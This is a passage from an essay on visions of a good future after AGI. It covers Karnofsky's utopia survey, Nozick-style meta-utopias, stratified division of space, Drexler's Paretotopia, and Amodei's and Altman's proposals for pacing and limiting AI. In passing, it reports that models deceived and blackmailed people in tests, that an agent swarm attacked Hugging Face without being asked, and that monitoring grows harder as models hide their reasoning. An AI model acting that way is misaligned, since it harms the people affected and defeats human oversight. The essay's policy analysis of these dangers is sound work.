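The reader based this on economic theorems that, under certain conditions, competitive markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Another participant pointed out that this is a weak standard. If two people value only food and have 100 loaves between them, a split of 99 to 1 is efficient, because the poorer one can gain only if the richer one loses. A world with one contented person and eight billion miserable ones could be efficient too. A second theorem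 is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way, so a fair outcome may depend more on the redistribution than on the markets.

The first reader agreed that redistribution mattered but thought existing tax systems and competition laws were a better place to start than entirely new institutions. That is sensible, but it leaves out part of what MacAskill wants, because a government can tax a harm only after people recognise it as one. In a society that saw nothing wrong with slavery, people would have traded slaves efficiently in a well-run market. Taxes and competition laws also need a government strong enough to enforce them against companies that own superintelligence, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

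### Getting to the intermediate state

Norman's complaint about missing routes also applies to viatopia, though the comparison with education makes this easy to miss. A teenager can go to an existing school and hear from adults who attended it what it led to. Humanity would have to build its equivalent of a school during the transition, with no earlier society's experience to learn from.

One newsletter reader objects to MacAskill's use of "we". Most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where humanity should go, the reader says, and the rest don't agree, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. But an intermediate aim requires less agreement than a final one. Two governments with opposed ideals may both want a lower risk of war. They will find it harder to agree on keeping options open, because whichever expects to come out ahead has a reason to close them.

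MacAskill leaves the details of viatopia to later essays. He has suggested that people might get there gradually, for instance through a global constitutional convention that the delegates keep extending as they discover more questions to consider. That might work once the convention had begun. But governments would first have to agree to hold it, and to put off their largest decisions until it finished, while some of them believed they were about to win the race to superintelligence.

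## Many societies under shared rules

People disagree about what a good future contains, and there is some evidence that no single description of one appeals to most of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected the most appealing utopias he could find, wrote some more himself, and asked several hundred people online to rate them on a five-point scale. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4.

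In the description that scored best, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and choose what education their children receive. Its high score surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. A utopia he had written that centered on government did very badly.

*What if AI development goes well*, a forum post on governing AI, cites this result as evidence that people prefer utopias with room for different kinds of life. But in the winning description, everyone could also afford whatever they wanted and had strong friendships, so people may have been rating the wealth and friendships as much as the freedom. A version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests that freedom was part of the appeal.

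The same average could also come from very different ratings. A utopia would score 3.5 if half the respondents gave it 3 and half gave it 4, in which case nobody would have found a society they loved. It would also score 3.5 if half gave it 5 and half gave it 2, in which case people might do well to sort themselves into different societies.

People rated single features much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry" averaged at least 4.5, as did the absence of violent conflict and of discrimination by race or gender. This may be partly because a description of a society combines many features. If it has ten, each liked by 93% of people, and liking one is independent of liking the others, only 0.93^10, or about 48%, of people will like all ten.

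### Why utopias sound unpleasant

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, which gives people challenges and often helps them become friends. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and each suits only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name, and notice when those things are missing.

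Karnofsky's example is a summary of *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community that Yudkowsky also criticises. Its members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on pursuits such as music and tennis. Each sentence of the summary describes an apparent improvement, but Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and people afraid to complain. When he read that the community raises children communally and disapproves of thanking people, it began to sound to him like *Brave New World*.

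Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes a less flattering explanation from Hanson's blog, which is that people say they want peace and justice but really want to win fights against other people, and utopia gives them no excuse to fight. If so, better descriptions of utopia won't make it much more appealing, though including plenty of sport in it might.

A writer can avoid these problems by describing only freedom and choice, but then readers have nothing to picture. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to solve this by describing several worlds. The most conservative is the present world without cancer, which is not very exciting but hard to object to. In the most radical, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would call a dystopia.

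In a world between them, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people make and enjoy extraordinary art and games. In one artwork, a person lives through fifty years of a fictional character's life, including a marriage and a divorce, to hear the right song in a bar at the end. People still compete for success and envy one another. In a slightly more radical version, practices like meditation have made them calmer and less jealous. Karnofsky doesn't expect any of these worlds to satisfy most readers, but he hopes each reader will find some point along the range that does.

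He also imagines a waiting room with a door to each world. Everyone starts there, chooses a door and decides how to reconsider the choice later. They might keep a pass code that brings them back at any time, or forget that the waiting room exists and find themselves there again after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door.

Karnofsky expects improvement to come gradually, as different people try different things, rather than from people designing a utopia and then building it. A change that would be frightening if everyone had to make it at once may be harmless if each person can choose whether to make it. For example, many people now treat sex almost as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, but people who want to be monogamous still can be.

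### Letting people choose their society

Nozick, who invented the experience machine, also set out a theory of utopia in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You imagine any world you like, with any people in it, but all of them can do the same and leave for a world of their own. If you imagine a world in which everyone else admires you and does your chores, they will leave for a similar world without you. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. That requires everyone there to be better off for having the others around.

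Nobody can create a real society by imagining it, so Nozick's practical version is a framework in which people can form communities and leave them freely. A community could be communist or strictly religious if its members wanted that. Nozick names dozens of very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Frank Sinatra and Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Nobody would need to design the best society in advance, because people could try several and abandon those that didn't work.

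The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes the result as a "meta-utopia", in which many utopias are possible. Nozick thought the framework was the same as a minimal state, which protects people's rights and enforces contracts but does little else. *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* explains that he had already defended the minimal state on separate grounds, and presented the match as a happy result. Someone who rejects his earlier argument could still like the framework, and might want its state to do more.

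Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a world where groups of like-minded people settle uninhabited islands and run them on whatever principles they choose. Anyone can leave at any time. A central government called UniGov collects taxes, keeps the peace and limits harms that spread from one island to another, such as pollution. Readers can picture the island they would like and ignore the rest, which may be why the idea sounds less uniform than most utopias.

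In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib imagine something similar across many planets. In the future they describe, some planets govern themselves with little outside interference. Planets also belong to federations, and larger federations have weaker rules. Goldstein and Salib would adapt existing markets and democracies instead of designing radically new institutions.

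### A child who wants to leave

Suppose Ruth is fourteen and has grown up on an island whose founders chose to live there and wanted to keep out the rest of the world. Everyone in Karnofsky's story starts in the waiting room and can choose a door, but Ruth was born behind one of the doors and never had that choice.

The island's law lets anyone leave, but Ruth's teachers have told her that the other islands are in ruins, so she has no reason to go. Nozick thought that children would somehow have to learn about the alternatives, but that their community might consider it essential that they didn't. Somebody from outside therefore has to visit the island, tell Ruth the truth and talk to her without her parents in the room.

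If she decides to go, she needs transport and a community that will accept her. Communities choose their own members, so they might all refuse a fourteen-year-old with no useful skills. The enforcer therefore has to run at least one place that takes everybody, and collect taxes to pay for it.

Her island may also demand repayment for her schooling. Nozick pointed out that people might owe something to a community that had educated them on agreed terms. But Ruth never agreed to any terms, and a debt she couldn't pay would keep her from leaving.

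It's also hard to say how old Ruth should be before she can choose. A six-year-old might want to leave home after an argument about bedtime. By twenty-five, Ruth might be like the orphan who stayed a monk because he couldn't imagine any other life. One possibility, adapted from Karnofsky's ten-year rule, is for every young person to spend some months elsewhere at seventeen and then decide whether to return. Her parents could fairly complain that this would end the way of life they founded the island to protect.

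The United States has faced a milder version of this conflict. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until age sixteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had told the court what she wanted.

To protect Ruth, an enforcer needs the power to inspect the island, teach its children and sometimes overrule their parents, which goes well beyond what people usually mean by a minimal state. If the state stays minimal, some children will never learn that they could leave. In the winning utopia in Karnofsky's survey, parents could choose their children's education and everyone could choose their own life, but these freedoms conflict in Ruth's case.

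### Dividing up the universe

Cleo Nardo's "Stratified utopia", which Norman summarises in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, would divide space between people with two kinds of values. People with "mundane" values care about things such as family, parties and sacred places, and mostly want what is nearby. People with "exotic" values, such as utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible, care about quantity and would be happy with distant galaxies. The proposal would therefore preserve recognisably human life in the space nearest Earth and use regions further out for increasingly exotic aims.

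Suppose the first group values the solar system at 99 and everything else at 1, while the second values all resources equally. If they tossed a coin for the whole universe, each would get 50 on average. If the first group took the solar system and the second took the rest, the first would get 99 and the second almost 100, because the solar system is a tiny part of the universe.

This doesn't work for two exotic groups that both want as many galaxies as possible, since every galaxy one gets is lost to the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that both could still gain by specialising and trading. If one group became good at propulsion and the other at computing, trade would let them reach more galaxies and use them better.

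The division also fails when people care what happens in someone else's share. Ann, who preferred leaving a galaxy untouched to settling it, could have one galaxy while Ben and Cara each took another. That might satisfy her if she only wanted some wilderness to survive, but not if she objected to anyone settling any galaxy. Someone who expected the distant regions to contain terrible suffering would have an even better reason to refuse the division.

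Norman says the shares could come from markets, bargaining, CEV or even a dictator with mixed tastes. Goldstein and Salib prefer private property in medium-sized pieces, even if the first to arrive get to keep what they claim. They argue that common ownership gives people little reason to develop what they share, and that if everyone owned a sliver of a planet, any owner could block a project that needed all of it. They expect trade to move resources to those who can make the best use of them. Rockefeller once dominated oil, for example, but Standard Oil doesn't dominate world markets today.

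The US government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil, but a company that owned most of a galaxy might not face any government that strong. Trade also favours whoever can pay, so a poor community might never be able to buy a planet, however good its way of life.

Stratified utopia makes a bargain between humans and superintelligent AI look easy for the AI to accept, because it would give up almost nothing by leaving the solar system to humans. But it might have to give up more later. Norman notes that groups with unlimited aims can trade with others while there are resources to spare, but will eventually want the ones others are using. The agreement would then have to protect humans even when keeping it meant giving up resources the AI wanted.

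### A power nobody can leave

Whoever protects Ruth needs authority over every island, so she can't escape that authority by moving. Norman thinks this probably isn't a decisive objection, because states already work in much the same way. You can emigrate from France, but you normally end up in another state.

If people can't leave a government, they need a way to remove the people running it, and democracy gives them one. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing in advance which policy is best.

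Elections may stop working if AIs can vote. People have children slowly and can't control how those children vote, but someone with enough computers might create a million AI voters who agreed with them. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that simply serve a particular person, and limiting either other AIs' share of the vote or how fast they reproduce. Somebody would have to decide which AIs had views of their own, and a wrong decision could let a few people control elections or deny most of the population a vote.

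Norman hopes that technology will make defence much easier than attack, so that communities can protect themselves without relying entirely on a central power. But defences that kept out an invading army might also keep out the inspector who came to talk to Ruth. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which AI screens everything that enters a community and nobody can get out. Ramsahoye also worries about the opposite extreme, in which one culture spreads everywhere. Competition might bring this about even if everyone were free to leave.

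Ramsahoye wants borders that people and ideas can cross but a hostile culture can't. This would suit Ruth, but someone has to decide which cultures are hostile. Ramsahoye suggests a virtual parliament in which AIs represent different cultures. Its decisions would need enforcing too, so communities would still be subject to a power they couldn't leave.

### Preventing domination without imposing values

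According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later divided ethics into layers and thought a society may enforce only the first, a set of rights against certain kinds of treatment. Enforcing those rights would clearly stop the islanders from locking Ruth in. It's less clear whether it would stop them from lying to her, and it probably wouldn't require them to teach her anything she would need elsewhere.

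People also disagree about when outsiders are protecting someone and when they are imposing foreign values. Norman mentions disputes over religious education and over how communities punish members who break their rules. Ramsahoye thinks British rulers in India ended a moral catastrophe when they banned sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. Few people today would want the practice back, but a foreign power ended it by force, and colonial rulers used similar arguments to defend much worse interventions.

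Digital minds would make the line even harder to draw. A community might create people who never wanted to leave, however badly their lives went. Their formal right to leave would be useless to them. Norman points out that to prevent this, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of minds people could create.

A rule against imposing values is itself an imposed value, but Norman thinks it commits people to less than the alternatives do. If one community makes a moral mistake, its members can learn from other communities or move to them, though that doesn't help the people it harms in the meantime. Ramsahoye counts permanent variety as a lesser moral catastrophe, because people would never abandon the worse societies for the better ones.

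### How states might adopt the rules

Alexander's islands are empty when the story begins, so no existing government has to give anything up. On Earth, states already claim nearly all the land. In the discussion around *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, one participant says that if California or Texas left the United States, the world would become more like the archipelago. There would be one more government to choose from, but people in California would be no freer to leave. Most countries already let their citizens leave, and Ruth's case suggests that the larger obstacle is finding a country that will admit them.

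Space is more like Alexander's islands, because nobody lives there yet. Governments could agree on a right to leave before anyone settled other planets. But a country that expected to get there first would have little reason to accept limits on how it ruled those planets.

Goldstein and Salib have an easier starting point, because many countries already have markets and elections. They also discuss economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why powerful people might give up some of their power. When a revolution threatens, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor won't expect them to keep that promise once the danger has passed. If the rich give everyone a vote, the promise becomes believable, because votes are hard to take away.

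This depends on the rich having something to fear. AI might help governments detect rebels early, which would give them less reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology could also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AIs with their own aims might make demands on rulers. These threats might make rulers compromise, but if small groups could do enormous damage, many people would probably want a stronger central government.

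A similar problem arises between countries. Forethought's *How to make the future better* suggests that the United States might find a way to commit itself to sharing the benefits of AGI and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries felt less need to race. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, they would want to know what would make the United States keep its promise after it had won the race.

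## Abundance, company leaders and scenarios that include a route

A promise to share is easier to keep when sharing costs little. If AI made the winner of the race enormously rich, the winner could give other countries more than they had ever had with only a small fraction of its wealth. Many people in the AI industry expect wealth on that scale and think it would supply most of what a good future needs, including health, free time and fewer reasons to fight. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse call a future of roughly this kind a "common-sense utopia".

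### What Amodei expects

Dario Amodei started out as a biologist and now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what AI might achieve if everything went right. He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do with a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay covers the first 5 to 10 years after such an AI exists.

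For each problem, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else would hold progress back. Cells grow at their own speed, so some experiments take weeks however clever the experimenter is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until it had a bigger accelerator. Laws and habits also slow progress. Over time, a clever enough AI could get around some of these limits, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

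He is most confident about biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of the field's progress and come about once a year. People could often have made these discoveries sooner. Biologists, for example, had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten a year, AI would make in 5 to 10 years the 50 to 100 discoveries that would otherwise take people 50 to 100 years.

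Amodei expects this to prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most mental illness, reduce cancer by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150. Some of these figures go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century (1 − 0.98^100), and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy did nearly double in the twentieth century, mostly because fewer children died, but living to 150 would require people to age more slowly. Amodei knows this and relies on the overall trend continuing. He also mentions drugs that make rats live 25–50% longer, which is encouraging but far from doubling the human lifespan.

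He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions hold poor countries back and intelligence may not fix them. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years.

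Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it could help whoever has it and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He hopes that healthier and happier people will be less drawn to authoritarian leaders, and that AI could help judges be impartial and help citizens get the public services they are entitled to. But he calls these ideas vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", so even on his account, abundance can't be relied on to bring good government.

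Amodei's view of meaning is close to Bostrom's. He thinks most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He will happily spend a day trying to bike up a mountain faster, although others are much better at it. He worries more about income. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, people can do the other 10% and may earn more than before, but he expects AI eventually to become so good and so cheap that this stops working. He suggests that governments might then pay everyone a basic income, or that AIs could run the economy and give people resources for whatever the AIs thought worth rewarding. The second option would give AIs a great deal of control over how people live, which Yudkowsky's laws of fun forbid.

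Amodei thinks most attempts to imagine a good world end up roughly here, because ordinary intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy all lead this way. He illustrates this with a novel about Banks's Culture, in which the hero defeats a cruel empire at its own game. But a novel is poor evidence that kind societies win, because its author chooses the outcome. And people who agree that no child should die of a curable disease can still disagree about what Ruth's parents may teach her, or whether anyone should settle a distant galaxy.

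### Would abundance make people cooperate?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that the prospect of abundance could itself make cooperation worthwhile. He calls the result Paretotopia. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and in a Paretotopia nearly everyone would be far better off than today. When total wealth is fixed, one side can gain only what another loses, but if it could grow a thousandfold, everyone would have much more to gain from the growth than from a larger share of what exists now.

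Suppose a country holds half of all resources, which total 1 unit. If it cooperates, growth will bring it 500. If it tries to seize more and succeeds, it will get 900. If it fails, the conflict will destroy the growth and leave it with the 0.5 it started with. Whether it should try depends on the risk of failure, *p*, and on how much it values each extra unit.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources is worth the same, so going from 500 to 1,000 matters no more than going from 0.5 to 1. The gamble then pays only if

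(1 − *p*) ln 900 + *p* ln 0.5 > ln 500, which means *p* < ln 1.8 / ln 1,800 ≈ 8%.

With linear utility, every unit is worth the same however many the country already has. The gamble pays if

900(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p* > 500, which means *p* < 400 / 899.5 ≈ 44%.

Without growth, success would bring 0.9 and failure would leave 0.25. The gamble would then be worth taking at risks of up to about 46% with logarithmic utility and 62% with linear utility. Abundance therefore makes both countries more cautious, but it has a much larger effect on the country with logarithmic utility, which values each extra unit less as it gets more.

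The argument also depends on how much a country would lose if its attack failed. If it would still have 100 units, the limit on the acceptable chance of failure with logarithmic utility would rise from 8% to about 27%, so promising a generous share even to aggressors would make aggression more tempting. A country that cared only about its share of the total would have half if it cooperated or if its attack failed, and 90% if its attack succeeded, so it should attack unless failure were certain. Bostrom's two billionaires, who both want the biggest yacht, think this way. Individuals usually care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, but governments and companies may care mainly about staying ahead.

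Even with logarithmic utility, the calculations assume that the country expects its rival to wait. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will strike first, take 900 and leave it with 100. Waiting is now worth less, and the country should gamble at any risk up to about 19%. The rival can reason the same way, so each has more cause to fear the other. The abundance view leaves out this "last scramble" for position.

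In 2024, Amodei proposed a route in which democracies win this scramble. They would secure the supply of computer chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. Then they would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to compete. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay ahead.

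The offer uses abundance much as Drexler suggests. But a rival might prefer to act before the coalition's lead became decisive, and it would have only the coalition's word that the sharing would continue. Amodei says the plan would need extraordinarily wise decisions about when to threaten and when to share.

### How Amodei's route changed

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay about the dangers on the way to a good future. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a warning to the world. Amodei calls his earlier essay the dream of a civilisation that has reached adulthood, while the new one is about the "rite of passage" before that.

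Amodei imagines advising a government on national security in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses, his analogy for powerful AI, suddenly appears. The geniuses might be hostile. They might obey anyone, including terrorists or a dictator. Even if they only wanted to trade, they might put most people out of work or change the world too fast for it to cope. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, because models learn many humanlike personalities from human writing and don't pursue a single goal relentlessly. But models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests, so he thinks the danger is real.

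At the time, he wanted only limited rules because he thought heavier ones might backfire and would need stronger evidence of danger than anyone had. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his remedies included training AI on a written "constitution" of values, monitoring it constantly and passing laws to make companies more open about their safety practices.

By September, Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had started to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He hadn't changed his mind about the future AI could bring, and still expected it to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

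Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democracies would also agree to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

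Unlike many people who call for delay, he says what the time would be for. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were so weak that researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from them. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The time would also let the public discuss how to use the technology.

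On 30 November Amodei added a proposal for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News describes the proposal in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before they trained or used a new model, let in independent evaluators, and submit to outside tests and audits. Authorities could block models that were too dangerous or whose safeguards didn't match their abilities. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

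Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. These are real steps, but six weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei wants. The waiting period might also slow progress by less than its full length, since a company could presumably keep using its older models to improve the next one.

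Some critics think pacing is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

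The same critic objects to what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best if Anthropic leads, so the company also has to race towards superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

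The parts of the plan that need governments have had a mixed reception. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Since then the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

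In two years, Amodei went from urging democracies to develop AI quickly to urging them to slow down, because of new evidence about the dangers. His picture of a good future stayed almost the same. That picture did little to settle how fast to develop AI, though this doesn't make it useless.

### Altman and the limits of superintelligence

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, puts more weight on giving everyone access to AI. In a post from February 2025, he wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had combined. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* calls this a naive dream of equality. Altman suggests giving everyone a "compute budget", a share of the computing power that AI needs.

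Two of Altman's claims in that post suggest that access wouldn't make people equal. He says an AI's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it. If each tenfold increase adds one step, a company with 1,000 times a citizen's budget would be only three steps ahead. But he also says the value of each further step rises faster than exponentially, so those three steps could be worth enough to leave citizens powerless against the company, even if everyone had the genius he promises.

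In another post, from June 2025, he proposed solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", as TechRadar's *Sam Altman says the robots are coming!* reports. This puts the two steps in order but doesn't explain how to carry out either, or what to do if somebody builds superintelligence before alignment is solved. A year later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan for AGI to benefit everyone. That plan also lacked a detailed roadmap, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*.

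On the day Amodei published his proposal for legislation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that goes further in one respect. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they want to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

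Amodei's waiting period would slow AI's improvement. Altman's proposal instead limits how far AI gets ahead of people, so it also implies a view of what a good future contains. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he says he doesn't want to be a Labrador, meaning that people should keep making decisions and inventing things instead of living like well-treated pets. The Culture, which Amodei admires, would probably fail this test because its machines are so much more capable than its people.

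To enforce the limit, companies would need a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity doesn't measure a model's goals, so two models with the same score could pose very different levels of danger. OpenAI wants to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor a model, which is more relevant to that danger. But Brockman says monitoring is getting harder because advanced models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

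### Routes with dates

Some people who imagine good futures try to include the route. One method is backcasting, which energy planners developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They choose a future and ask what would have to happen just before it, then just before that, until they reach something people could do now. Forecasters instead start from the present and ask what will probably happen.

Suppose the goal is a world without malaria in 2040. By 2038, health workers would need to have given nearly everyone at risk a vaccine that works after one dose, an advance Amodei hopes for. Factories would have to start making it by 2035, so the final trials might have to begin in 2031, and somebody would need to start raising money for them next year. The dates are invented to illustrate how working backward from a distant goal can identify a near-term task.

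The method works less well when other people are trying to stop you. Mosquitoes evolve, but people can also learn your plan and work against it. A government planning to share control of superintelligence in 2035 would have to consider what its rivals would do at every stage, which a single chain of steps can't show.

The Future of Life Institute used a version of backcasting in a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants described a world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. They had to supply a timeline of events for every year from 2022 and stories about an ordinary day, which is where Yudkowsky thinks a utopia should start. The rules also required the world to have avoided major wars and other global catastrophes. This made entrants think about how people might avoid them, but it also kept entrants from concluding that most routes end badly.

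Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, has published two scenarios that run to 2035. In one, people develop AI mainly as tools for particular jobs, such as scientific research, and avoid building general-purpose agents that act on their own. In the other, many groups develop AI and concentrate on defences against threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics, so that no single power has to protect everyone.

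Each scenario needs an explanation of why nobody would spoil it. A company that builds an agent may be able to do the same work more cheaply than a person using a tool. Companies already have agents that work on their own, so the tool scenario would now require them to give those agents up. In the scenario with many defenders, the defences must be ready before the same spread of technology lets small groups carry out terrible attacks. Researchers at recent workshops on life after AGI have similarly asked which good arrangements would last.

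Dates make problems of this kind easier to see. Suppose a timeline has AI capable of escaping human control in 2028, but countries don't agree on inspections until 2030. A reader can ask what keeps people safe for those two years. An undated vision that included both would hide the gap.

People can also check dated predictions as the dates pass. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. OpenAI's claim in 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move, suggests that the prediction for 2026 was about right. But such checks only test how well Altman predicts technology, not whether making superintelligence cheap and widely available would lead to a good society.

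Nobody seems to have tested whether routes like these work, and testing them would be hard. Judges can say whether a timeline to 2045 is plausible and appealing, but they can't compare the next twenty years with and without the plan. They could get better evidence than a good story provides by asking hostile teams to look for ways to break the plan, or by checking whether people who do the exercise make different decisions afterwards.

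A detailed route can also seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it more vivid even as it lowers the probability. If a timeline needs one event a year for twenty years, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole timeline has about a 12% chance (0.9^20). A route is more useful if it also includes what people should do when a step fails.

### Whose future is it?

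The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the whole project of trying to create utopia through AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the project grew out of a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They think promises to save or perfect humanity help a few rich people justify building AGI and gathering power, while distracting from the harm AI already does to people, such as discrimination by AI systems and the exploitation of workers who prepare training data.

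They also object that AGI is too vague a goal to test properly. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it should carry, but nobody can list everything that a machine meant to do anything might do. They would prefer systems built for specific purposes, which is close to Existential Hope's tool scenario.

One reply is that an idea can have a bad history and still be right. Wanting to cure genetic disease doesn't commit anyone to forced sterilisation, and Amodei's "biological freedom" means people choose for themselves. But he also expects parents to screen embryos for mental illness, and accepts that this will be controversial. If nearly all parents did it, those who refused might face strong pressure even if no law required it. The history is relevant because eugenicists were also confident that they knew which lives were better.

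Amodei anticipated the charge of self-interest. In 2024 he wrote that Anthropic usually talked about risks partly because AI companies that talk about amazing benefits can sound like propagandists. But warnings can also help a company by making its product sound powerful and its leaders responsible. Quartz read his January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Alberto says some readers dismissed the September one as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that companies were calling for a slower pace while raising money to build more capable AI.

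Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day his November essay on safety came out, after investors noticed a passage about Anthropic using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies.

None of this shows the visions are wrong. A malaria vaccine would save lives even if it made its inventor rich. Motives matter more when readers must take a claim on trust, such as Amodei's estimate that AI could increase the rate of biological discoveries tenfold. Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's sincerity than essays. Anthropic has delayed a model, and OpenAI says that pausing some of its work in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies gave up, though evaluators inside them might be able to.

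It's also unclear how much a focus on the distant future draws attention away from present harms. Amodei devotes a section to global poverty, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only the rich world. Some measures could help with both present and future harms. For example, an independent tester could check whether a model discriminates as well as whether it deceives its developers. But a law aimed only at superintelligence would do nothing for an underpaid worker who labels data. Anyone who says the two concerns don't conflict should be able to explain how their plan would help such workers.

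The criticism is most convincing about who gets to choose. Amodei thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and he wants the public to have a say. But while the five principles he proposes would let governments stop a model because it was unsafe, they would not help people who thought it was safe but didn't want the future it was bringing.

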